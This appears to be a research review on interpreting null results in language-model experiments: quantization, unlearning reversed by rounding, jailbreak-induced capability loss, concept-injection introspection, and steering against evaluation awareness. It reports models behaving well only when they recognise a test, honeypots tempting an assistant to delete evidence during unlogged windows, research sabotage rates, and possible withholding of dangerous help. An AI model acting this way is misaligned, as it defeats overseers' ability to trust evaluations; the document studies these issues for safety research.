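KL divergence gives only a rough idea of how often an intervention changes a model's most likely token. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared it with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation (a median ratio of 1.05). The conversion from KL varied fourfold between models and texts. Off-target KL is still useful for matching interventions within one model, but total variation is better for estimating how often the most likely token changed.

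### The rounding itself, or any disturbance of that size

Kaya did find a real shift at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 requests designed to get around its refusals, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. To find out whether any change of that size would have done the same, Kaya took the rounding error, which is the rounded weights minus the original ones, and altered it in several ways before adding it to the model:

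| Change to the weights | Shift in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Real rounding error | −10.3 |
| Half the error | −5.8 |
| Error with its sign reversed | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise of the same size, three versions | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six random controls average −1.1 points, and Kaya concludes that the shift depends on the specific rounding error. The shift also changes roughly steadily with the size and sign of the error, which supports this conclusion. But the shuffled versions alone average −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so the pattern of the error probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

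Half the rounding error was enough to reduce compliance by 5.8 points, but it raised the average prediction error on ordinary replies by only 0.005 nats per token, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change. The 4-bit copy also refused harmless requests written in the same style 5.7 points more often, so it was not simply safer.

### Lost knowledge or unfinished reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and quantization can disrupt this reasoning even when the model can still solve the problem. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems. Quantizing it to 3 bits reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and increased its average reasoning length from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

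The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by cause. In the original model, 19 of 72 failures contained the right answer somewhere in the reasoning, but the model abandoned it. In the 3-bit copy, this happened in 139 of 265 failures. Counting all these cases as correct would raise the scores to 89% for the original and 75% for the copy, so abandoned answers account for about 24 of the 39 points the copy lost. That estimate is generous, because a model that tries many answers over thousands of tokens can reach the right one by luck. Other failures rose from 53 to 126, so the copy had also become worse at the mathematics.

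A recovery test supports this reading. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "but", which often begin a new round of doubt. This cut the number of abandoned answers by up to 58% and raised accuracy by up to 14.2%. Penalising random words had no such benefit. Penalising "wait" doesn't teach the model any mathematics, so it must already have been able to solve the additional problems it got right.

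Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, studied 2-bit models that fall into repetition. If a usable answer appears before the repetition starts, the model probably had trouble stopping. If none appears, it may never have found a solution. Their remedy returns the earlier answer when there is one and otherwise starts again with the full-precision model. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 17.2% to 74.2% on the same mathematics problems. But the full-precision model supplied some of those answers, so the gain doesn't measure what the 2-bit copy could still do.

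Unfinished reasoning doesn't explain every loss of accuracy. Compressed to 2 bits, Qwen3-32B fell from 88.5% to 77.5% on WinoGrande, although it finished its reasoning on 98% of questions. Unfinished reasoning can account for at most 2 of those 11 percentage points.

A limit on answer length can also cause failures. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that 3-bit and 4-bit models may keep their accuracy but need more tokens to reach an answer. Under a tight limit, some of these models would run out of tokens before answering and appear to have lost the ability. Raising the limit is a simple test, though it may not help 2-bit models. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised it from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens for Qwen3-32B on hard science questions, the original model's accuracy improved but the 2-bit copy's barely changed.

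For each wrong answer, an experimenter can therefore record whether the reasoning finished, whether the right answer appeared in it, and whether the final answer had the required form. A more direct check for the zinc question is to compare the probabilities the quantized model gives "hydrogen", "oxygen" and "chlorine" immediately after the question. If "hydrogen" is still much more probable than the other two, the model has probably kept the fact and lost some of its ability to write an answer.

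### Why gibberish does not show that knowledge is gone

A model that never learned chemistry should answer the zinc question with a fluent wrong guess or admit that it doesn't know, just as a person who never studied chemistry can still form sentences. If a developer trains a model to forget chemistry and it then answers with a string of fragments, the fragments show only that the training made the right answer unlikely. The information may still be in the weights.

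The best comparison is a model trained from the start without the material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, had such a model for an experiment with BBC news articles. They asked questions about the articles that the models were supposed to forget and about others that they were supposed to remember. The scores measure how much an answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 100:

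| Model | Forget: full precision | Forget: 4 bits | Remember: full precision | Remember: 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Never trained on the articles to forget | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, no safeguard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unlearned, with a safeguard | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |

Both unlearned models were trained to make the correct text less likely, but only one was penalized for changing its predictions on the articles to remember. The model without this penalty scored zero on the articles to forget, but only because it could no longer answer anything. A model that never saw those articles scored 33.1, so a score of zero indicates damage rather than perfect forgetting.

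With the safeguard, the model scored 27.1 at full precision, which looks much more like real forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, the score rose to 50.9, close to the original model's 54.4 at the same precision. Rounding can't add knowledge of the news to a model, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Across the methods with a safeguard, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and models at 4 bits kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

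The score on the articles the model was meant to remember also nearly doubled, from 23.1 to 45.8. This suggests that much of the apparent forgetting at full precision was broader suppression that rounding partly reversed. A developer looking only at the first column would have missed both problems.

### How rounding can bring knowledge back

Zhang and colleagues point out that safeguarded unlearning changes the weights very little. In their example, the largest weight in a block is 200 and the gap between 4-bit values is 25. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both the old and new weights round to 25. At 8 bits the gap is about 1.56, so they round to different values, 29.7 and 32.8. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and concludes that when enough weights round to their original values, the rounded unlearned model is almost the same as the rounded original.

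This account is incomplete, because a small change sometimes pushes a weight across a boundary. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 3 pushes about 12% of them across, and each of those moves by 25, so the average change is still 3. Rounding replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large jumps, and it isn't obvious that this should undo the forgetting unless the forgetting was fragile.

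Wang and colleagues argue that it was. They find that small changes to the unlearned weights sharply alter the measure of forgetting but have a milder effect on how well the model performs on material it should remember. Rounding the weights can therefore push the model out of the narrow region where it appears to have forgotten. They report that unlearned news models retained about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. These figures match the average scores for reproducing the articles word for word, so they aren't directly comparable with the question scores in the table.

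Kaya's controls could help separate the two explanations. If a shuffled rounding error also brings the articles back, then disturbing the weights in general can undo the forgetting. If only the real rounding does, the more important factor is that rounding returns the weights to the values the original model has after rounding.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make forgetting survive quantization. During unlearning, they imitated rounding on the most sensitive weights and trained only the layers most responsible for the unwanted knowledge. With the same basic method as in the last row of the table, the 4-bit score on the articles to forget fell from 50.9 to 33.0, near the 36.0 of a model that never saw them. The score on the articles to remember was 38.9, below that model's 46.5. This is an improvement, but rounding is a weaker test of a model whose training imitated it, and the knowledge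 might still return by another route.

### Relearning and probing

Relearning is one such route. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) cites earlier studies that recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning or probing. In a relearning test, an evaluator trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. The evaluator has to compare the gain with that of a model that never knew the facts, just as other recovery tests that use training need a second model for comparison.

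A probe can be used to test whether a model's activations contain knowledge that doesn't reach the output. Vanagas and colleagues tested probes on a system that switches off parts of a model's weights for users who should not have access to certain abilities. They fitted a linear probe to half of the questions and scored it on the other half. For comparison, they made a version of the model that kept all of its knowledge but scrambled the answer letters at the end, so a probe should still find the answers.

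Measured hidden knowledge was 13% of the scrambled version's for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity. The researchers conclude that their method mostly removes knowledge instead of masking it. But the method had lowered accuracy on these questions by only 3.8 points in biology and 5.3 in chemistry, and raised it by 1.0 in cybersecurity, so there was very little loss to explain. Probes fitted at each layer could still detect knowledge after every part the researchers had switched off.

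The chemistry probe also scored only 34.3% on the unaltered model, which answered 47.8% of the questions correctly. The probe missed knowledge that the model was using in its answers, so a low probe score can't show that the knowledge is absent.

### When a lower baseline looks like resistance

To investigate why cybersecurity knowledge seemed harder to suppress, Vanagas and colleagues changed one weight matrix at a time in Qwen3-1.7B. They tested each of the model's 84 suitable matrices at nine reduced sizes, which gave 756 interventions. They kept the 586 that raised perplexity on ordinary text by no more than 10%, so that severe general damage would not dominate the comparison.

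For each domain, they measured how much an intervention reduced the model's preference for the right answer, relative to the typical strength of its preferences. For a strong intervention (the 90th percentile), the reduction was 0.197 in biology, 0.242 in chemistry and 0.079 in cybersecurity. On these figures, cybersecurity knowledge looks roughly two and a half to three times as hard to disturb as knowledge in the other two domains.

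However, the unaltered model correctly answered 68% of the questions in biology, 53% in chemistry and only 43% in cybersecurity. An intervention can't make an answer wrong if it was already wrong, so the researchers selected 87 questions per domain that the unaltered model had answered correctly, with the same mix of answer letters and similar positions in each domain's ranking of preferences.

The difference between cybersecurity and biology then almost disappeared. The strong interventions turned right answers wrong 2.3 percentage points more often in cybersecurity than in biology (95% interval −3.4 to 6.9). In chemistry, they still did so about 10 points more often than in cybersecurity. Lower baseline accuracy therefore explained much of the apparent gap between cybersecurity and biology, but not the gap with chemistry.

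The matching may have overcorrected. If the model guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know, its 43% score in cybersecurity means it knows about 24% of the answers and guesses another 19% correctly. Nearly half of its right answers in cybersecurity would then be guesses, compared with about a sixth in biology. Guesses are probably easy to change, so they could make cybersecurity knowledge look more fragile than it is. Asking each question in several forms and keeping only the questions that the model answers consistently would reduce this problem.

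The study also shows why a perplexity cap on each intervention isn't enough when an experimenter combines several. In a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, three sets of cuts each changed accuracy on unrelated subjects by at most 1.6 points, but together they lowered it by 17.1. Measuring interventions on the same questions used to choose them also overstated their effect. The cuts chosen to suppress chemistry in Qwen lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on those questions, but by only 5.3 on new ones.

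### Answers obtained under attack

Evaluators sometimes use adversarial inputs, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, to test whether it can help with something dangerous. A poor answer may mean that the model lacks the ability. But the attack may also have distracted the model or made the question harder to understand, so the answer may understate what the model can do.

It is hard to measure this loss on the dangerous questions themselves, because the model refuses them without the attack and there is no baseline. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, instead used benchmark questions with known answers. They asked each question with and without an attack and calculated

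loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy.

The study tested 28 attacks on five benchmarks, mostly about biology, and tried ten ways of asking for the answer so that a poor prompt would not exaggerate the loss in performance. More capable models lost less, partly because weaker models more often failed to understand questions altered by the attacks. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the study, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. Under the strongest attack, Opus lost only 2%.

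These figures can give a rough correction. If an attacked model scores 30% on a dangerous task and the typical loss is 33.1%, its normal score might be about 45%. If the typical loss is 7.7%, its normal score would be about 33%. The correction doesn't account for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that falls from 40% to 30% has a relative loss of 25%, but it has lost two thirds of its advantage over chance.

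The harmless questions should also require similar work to the dangerous task. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under a selection of the attacks. A correction based on simple factual questions would therefore probably be too small for a dangerous project that requires planning.

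Testing a model on harmless questions can't show whether it holds back on dangerous ones. A model could answer a biology exam perfectly under attack and still give deliberately weak help with a weapon. If an attack only slightly lowers a capable model's score on harmless questions, damage from the attack is unlikely to explain a failure on dangerous ones, but the evaluator still has to find out whether the model lacks the ability or is withholding it.

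## Can a model report a concept injected into its activations?

In research on introspection, an experimenter adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything. If it answers "no", it may have no access to the change, or it may have access and not report it. The vector may also have been too weak to register, or so strong that the model can't answer sensibly. An experimenter who steers a model and asks it about zinc can later remove the vector and ask again. That doesn't help here, because the question is about the vector itself, and without it there is nothing to report.

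### The original experiment

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models with this method, which he calls concept injection. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a vector for bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
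3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, add the vector at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Run the same conversation without the vector to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the thought before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own odd words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters" and then changed its answer.

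Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. At the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At high strengths, the concept dominated the text. With a vector for dust, the model described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths it often wrote garbled text. These replies fail the test, but the model might still have been able to report a weaker injection.

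At low strengths the model usually denied that anything had happened, and these denials are harder to interpret. The model did not report some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others. In one trial with a vector for "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The injection had clearly affected the output. The model may have registered the injection without reporting it, or it may only have become more likely to write about oceans.

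Opus 4.1 reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false positives. Base models did too, and none of them reported an injection more often when there was one than when there wasn't, so a "yes" from such a model is not evidence of introspection.

### When steering favours "yes"

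A vector could also make "yes" more likely regardless of the question. To check for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The share of "yes" answers didn't rise.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concepts into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Injection in the first layer at the highest strength raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 logits on this question, and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by almost zero on average.

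Without this control, the result would have looked excellent, because Hahami and colleagues first counted a trial as correct if the injection moved the model towards "yes" at all. That gave 97.3% accuracy in that setting. But the unaltered model favoured "no" by 3.96 logits, so on average it would still have answered "no" after the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same bias towards "no" in small models and notes that it may not arise in larger ones.

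A control question about breathing underwater is very different from a question about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, added control questions that were more similar. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. In some trials they asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the steered model said "yes" to this question as often as it did when asked about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

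At other layers, Qwen's reports about itself were more common. Even there, with one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate for the real question, so a bias towards "yes" probably explains only part of the effect at those layers.

Another remedy is to ask a question that a model can't get right just by tending to say "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, where chance was 10%. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where chance was 50%. So the model that had seemed to have no introspective ability could report something about its activations, at least when the injections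 were in early layers. When they were in later layers, both scores fell to chance.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, combined the two kinds of question by asking the model to say which of ten words had received an injection, or to answer "none". They read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so they needed no judge and the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. Three models found the right position in 44–66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. These figures overstate the models' typical accuracy, because the researchers used only the concepts that had worked best in calibration.

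The "none" option also revealed that the false positive rate depends on the answer format, which a choice of only ten positions would have hidden. On trials without an injection, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order, but 97% of the time when they were letters in the usual order. Experimenters therefore have to measure false positives separately for each answer format.

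### Which replies count

Lederman and Mahowald used another language model to sort the replies into five categories:

| Category | Description | Included in the detection rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Describes mental states coherently | Yes |
| Denies introspection | Denies having thoughts or being able to introspect | Yes |
| Garbled | Contains broken or heavily repeated text | No |
| Off topic | Doesn't answer the question | No |
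| Hallucination | Describes things that aren't in the question | No |

They calculated detection rates from the first two categories only. Lindsey instead counted incoherent replies as failures, so his 20% isn't directly comparable with their rates, which peaked at 54% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Dropping incoherent replies can also bias the rate, as in any steering experiment.

Lederman and Mahowald kept only the injection strengths for Llama at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer and the peak detection rate was at least 25%. The first condition is lenient, since a detection rate could be based on only one reply in 20. The second selects strengths by their results, so the detection rate at a new strength would probably be lower than the published rates.

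Incoherence can also be mistaken for resistance to steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect injections and then steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained models gave the intended wrong answer more often than the untrained ones (35% against 21% for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over six steering strengths). But at the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen's replies were incoherent, so in many trials it avoided the wrong answer only because it gave no usable answer.

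### Whether any disturbance would do

Lindsey found that random vectors worked less well than concept vectors, though they should work equally well if models simply report that something has disturbed them. Opus 4.1 reported no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 of 100. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, models located random injections less often than they would have by guessing among the ten positions. They could score below chance because they were also allowed to answer "none".

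These comparisons matched the vectors by length, not by how much they disturbed the model, so it is unclear whether Opus responds to concepts in particular or to any disturbance above a certain size.

Models can sometimes report the injection of a random vector. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added vectors four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences. With injections at layer 6, the base version of OLMo 3 32B identified the right sentence in 43% of trials with concept vectors and 33% with random ones, compared with 11% for guessing. At this strength, most of the model's success doesn't depend on the vector representing a concept.

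### Removing the vector before the question

In Lindsey's method the vector stays on while the model writes, so the push it is supposed to report also distorts the report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a way to separate the two. As a model reads, it stores some of its intermediate results for each token in a cache, and it uses this cache when it processes later tokens. They ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers:

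1. They fixed the text of the first turn, which consisted of a message describing the experiment and a short reply written in advance.
2. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model read this text, which altered the results stored in the cache.
3. They removed the vector and added a second message, asking whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token.

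The model wrote nothing while the vector was on, so it could not infer the injection from odd words in its own output, and the vector could not directly garble its answer. The altered cache could still have damaged the model, but on factual questions with clear answers, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the model could still answer simple questions normally.

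With only a description of the experiment, the model almost always said "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explained how information from earlier activations can reach later tokens, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. These are the average probabilities of "yes" over nine concepts:

| Prompt | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the experiment only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
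| Description and explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document raised the probability of a "yes" with an injection by more than a general bias toward "yes" would explain. Without an injection, it roughly quadrupled the odds of a "yes". The same increase in odds with an injection would have raised the probability from 0.3% to only about 1.2%. Length alone doesn't explain the rise either, since filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this description.

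Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the network, using a logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an intermediate layer. With an injection, a signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48. The probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar drop in their much larger models. In trials where those models coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. On unrelated questions whose answer is "no", injections lowered this ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the signal.

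The intermediate layers also contained information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They scored the answers in bits, from 0 if the model's choice was unrelated to the injected concept to 3.17 if the choice always identified it. The score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. The best of 24 prompts scored 1.66 bits, with "programming" identified almost every time and "cats" and "bread" never.

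### Why this points to a silent capacity

The two rows of the table come from the same model with the same injections. The document was the same in trials with and without an injection, so the model couldn't have used it to learn which trials contained one. The document therefore seems to have brought out an ability that the model already had. Someone who had tested only the first prompt would have seen no useful difference between 0.2% and 0.3% and could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

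The evidence against a general bias is good but not perfect. Stable answers to the factual questions are weaker evidence than they look, because a bias would barely change the probability of an answer the model is almost certain of. An increase from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. If the probability of "yes" on a factual question starts at 0.001%, the same multiplication raises it to only 0.08%, which would count as no change.

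Opinion questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control. The same push would take an answer that starts near 50% to about 99%, but the average moved by at most 8 points. The most troublesome controls were factual questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection moved these by up to 26 points, and in several conditions it moved them more than the question about injected thoughts. Injection may therefore have a larger effect wherever the model is unsure.

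The ability also depends on the prompt in ways that nobody fully understands. With only the description of the experiment, accuracy (averaged over trials with and without an injection) was at chance, 50.1%. It fell to 42% when one of the other documents was added to the same description, and reached 84.0% with the best of the 24 prompts. That prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with meaningless filler text in place of a document. A model might answer that question correctly just because the injection made the concept prominent, without detecting that its activations had been changed. Llama-3.3-70B reached 75% without the explanatory document but only 38% with it, so a prompt that brings out a report in one model can suppress it in another.

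### What keeps the report out of the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to deny having unusual abilities, but they didn't test this. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, give some evidence for it in Gemma3-27B. When they removed the direction associated with refusals, the model reported 63.8% of injections instead of 10.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The base model couldn't tell trials with an injection from trials without one, claiming to detect an injection in about 40% of both.

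Macar and colleagues also found internal features that promote a default answer of "no". An injection normally makes these features less active, which allows the model to say "yes". When the researchers reset the features to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and asked it to name the concept. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 58% before the reset. The reset had made the model much less likely to report the injection but left most of its ability to name the concept. An experimenter who gets a "no" could start the reply in the same way to see whether the model can still name the concept.

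Zou and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads. One group of heads influences whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When they reset the first group to the values it has without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even when the later heads still supplied the position.

Training can also get a model to report injected concepts. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added to every input, on examples with 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, it raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points without adding false positives. As in the earlier recovery tests with a constant push, this suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to report the concepts.

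Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained many more parameters. Qwen2.5-32B then detected 95.5% of new concepts, up from 7.9%, but this looks more like a newly learned skill than one the model already had. A trained Gemma model detected vectors that pointed in similar directions to the training vectors, but almost never detected others. The training also cut the Gemma model's score on mathematical word problems from 83% to 13%. These results show that a model can learn to detect steering, but they are little evidence of what the untrained model could do.

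### Information that a model contains but cannot report

A signal inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model is withholding a report. Rubin and colleagues tested this by comparing OLMo 3 32B's answers with those of a linear probe that they trained to read the position of an injection from the model's activations. The injections were in the first layer this time:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
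|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was almost always right, while the model was at chance (11.1%). This doesn't show that the model was withholding an answer, because the probe also worked on a network with random weights, which can't report anything. An injection leaves traces in later activations because each token draws on earlier ones, and a probe can find these traces even if the model has never learned to use them.

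The model's score also depended heavily on the injection layer. In the finished base model, moving the injection from the first layer to layer 6 reduced correct answers from 89.6% to 37.7%, while the probe still scored 83%. A poor result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability in general.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have stronger evidence than a successful probe would provide. Their lens uses the model's own word-prediction step, so it wasn't trained to find injections. Changing the prompt also made the signal appear in the output.

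Ferrara's study of eight open models, mentioned earlier for its control directions, found that the models' pooled reports did not distinguish real interventions from sham ones. The pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and an equivalence test limited any advantage over chance to 0.0015. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial when asked whether anything had changed, but it stated lower confidence after real interventions (a score of 0.647). Its stated confidence therefore contained some information about the intervention that its yes-or-no answers missed.

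Ferrara (2026) reports one of the best-controlled null results in this research in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. He injected a direction that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain, then asked models whether anything had changed and, if so, what. As controls, he used random directions that disrupted the output equally, and a condition in which the model saw its altered text without the injection. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. These trials reused 120 tasks, so a cautious upper limit on the rate is about 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 2,880 independent trials would give.

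The injection affected the model's choices, but its reports didn't reflect the change. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction injected and 29% with a sadness direction. A probe also distinguished the two directions almost perfectly at the point where the model gave its report.

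Ferrara also kept the vector on during the question and the reply. At about the strength used in the original pain research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that strength, Llama 3.1 8B named pain in 37.8% of reports, but the same steered model also named it in 38.3% of cases when judging the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Its reports therefore don't by themselves show introspection, though a modest real effect is still possible because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.8 to 9.7 points. At this higher strength, at least 65% of the models' reports gave no usable answer in the required format. The result at the lower strength is more informative because the models could still answer the question.

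As a positive control, Ferrara trained models to report the injected state, and they did so without error on new tasks, so the experiment would have registered correct reports. The untrained models may still have been unable to make them, because models trained on some directions named new ones at most 6% of the time. The null result also doesn't rule out an ability that the untrained models have but don't show. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a close relative of the Qwen2.5-32B that Ferrara tested, seemed unable to report injections until Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their document.

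### What the models are detecting

A model can correctly report an injection without identifying the injected concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", whereas partial access to the concept should have tended to produce related words. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, detection rates hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in later layers. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual without recognising its content, and that steering during the reply pushes the right word into it.

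On this view, the information about concepts in the latent-introspection study may show only that the injected concept persists in the model and influences its choices. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it represents its own states as such.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models detect interventions on their activations. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model could appear to detect the injection when it has only detected that something is unusual. To separate these possibilities, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without intervening on its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third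 option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

They also point out that a simple program could pass the usual test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain length. Few people would call that introspection. Zou and colleagues disagree that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They count it as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't just translate that change directly into words.

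Part of this dispute is about what to call the ability, but it also affects how to read a null result. A model that can't name an injected concept may still detect that something has changed, so experimenters should test naming and detection separately. They should also test separately whether the model can tell an injection from a strange prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't tested whether their hidden signal distinguishes the two, which they could do directly by adding prompts like those of Singh and colleagues to their experiment. If the signal for "yes" is equally strong after a strange prompt, the model is probably detecting, without reporting it, that something is unusual rather than that its activations have changed.

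## What safety claims can rest on a null result

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, so safety testers inject vectors to try to suppress this evaluation awareness and check whether the model starts to misbehave. If it does, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. If it doesn't, they would like to conclude that it would behave just as well in real use. But the steering may have failed to remove the awareness, or it may have left the model too damaged to carry out a harmful plan.

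### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 honeypots, scenarios that seem to offer a model a chance to misbehave unnoticed. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nothing is logged. The model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, according to its safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). That puts the misbehavior rate below about 3%, but only for scenarios like these, and the model said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test.

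Anthropic then steered the model:

1. It chose 14 vectors related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a fictional scenario and one that describes a real scenario.
2. It steered against one vector at a time, at every token.
3. It tuned the strength by hand, looking for the largest visible effect without serious degradation.
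4. It used a classifier to find garbled transcripts and excluded them.
5. As a control, it repeated the procedure with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the other features.

All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most stayed at zero or between 1% and 5%. The random features caused no misbehaviour. Anthropic ran two other tests as well:

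| Test | Mentions testing, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The random features are good evidence that not just any push makes this model misbehave. But there are only ten of them, so a vector with no special effect would still beat them all about 9% of the time. Their lengths match only those of the ten chosen features. Anthropic did not standardise the four vectors from prompt pairs, so those have no matched control.

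The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, at a strength that Anthropic chose partly for its visible effects, so it is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The zero for financial crimes is also hard to interpret. The model mentioned testing in only 10% of those scenarios, so the steering may have had little awareness to remove.

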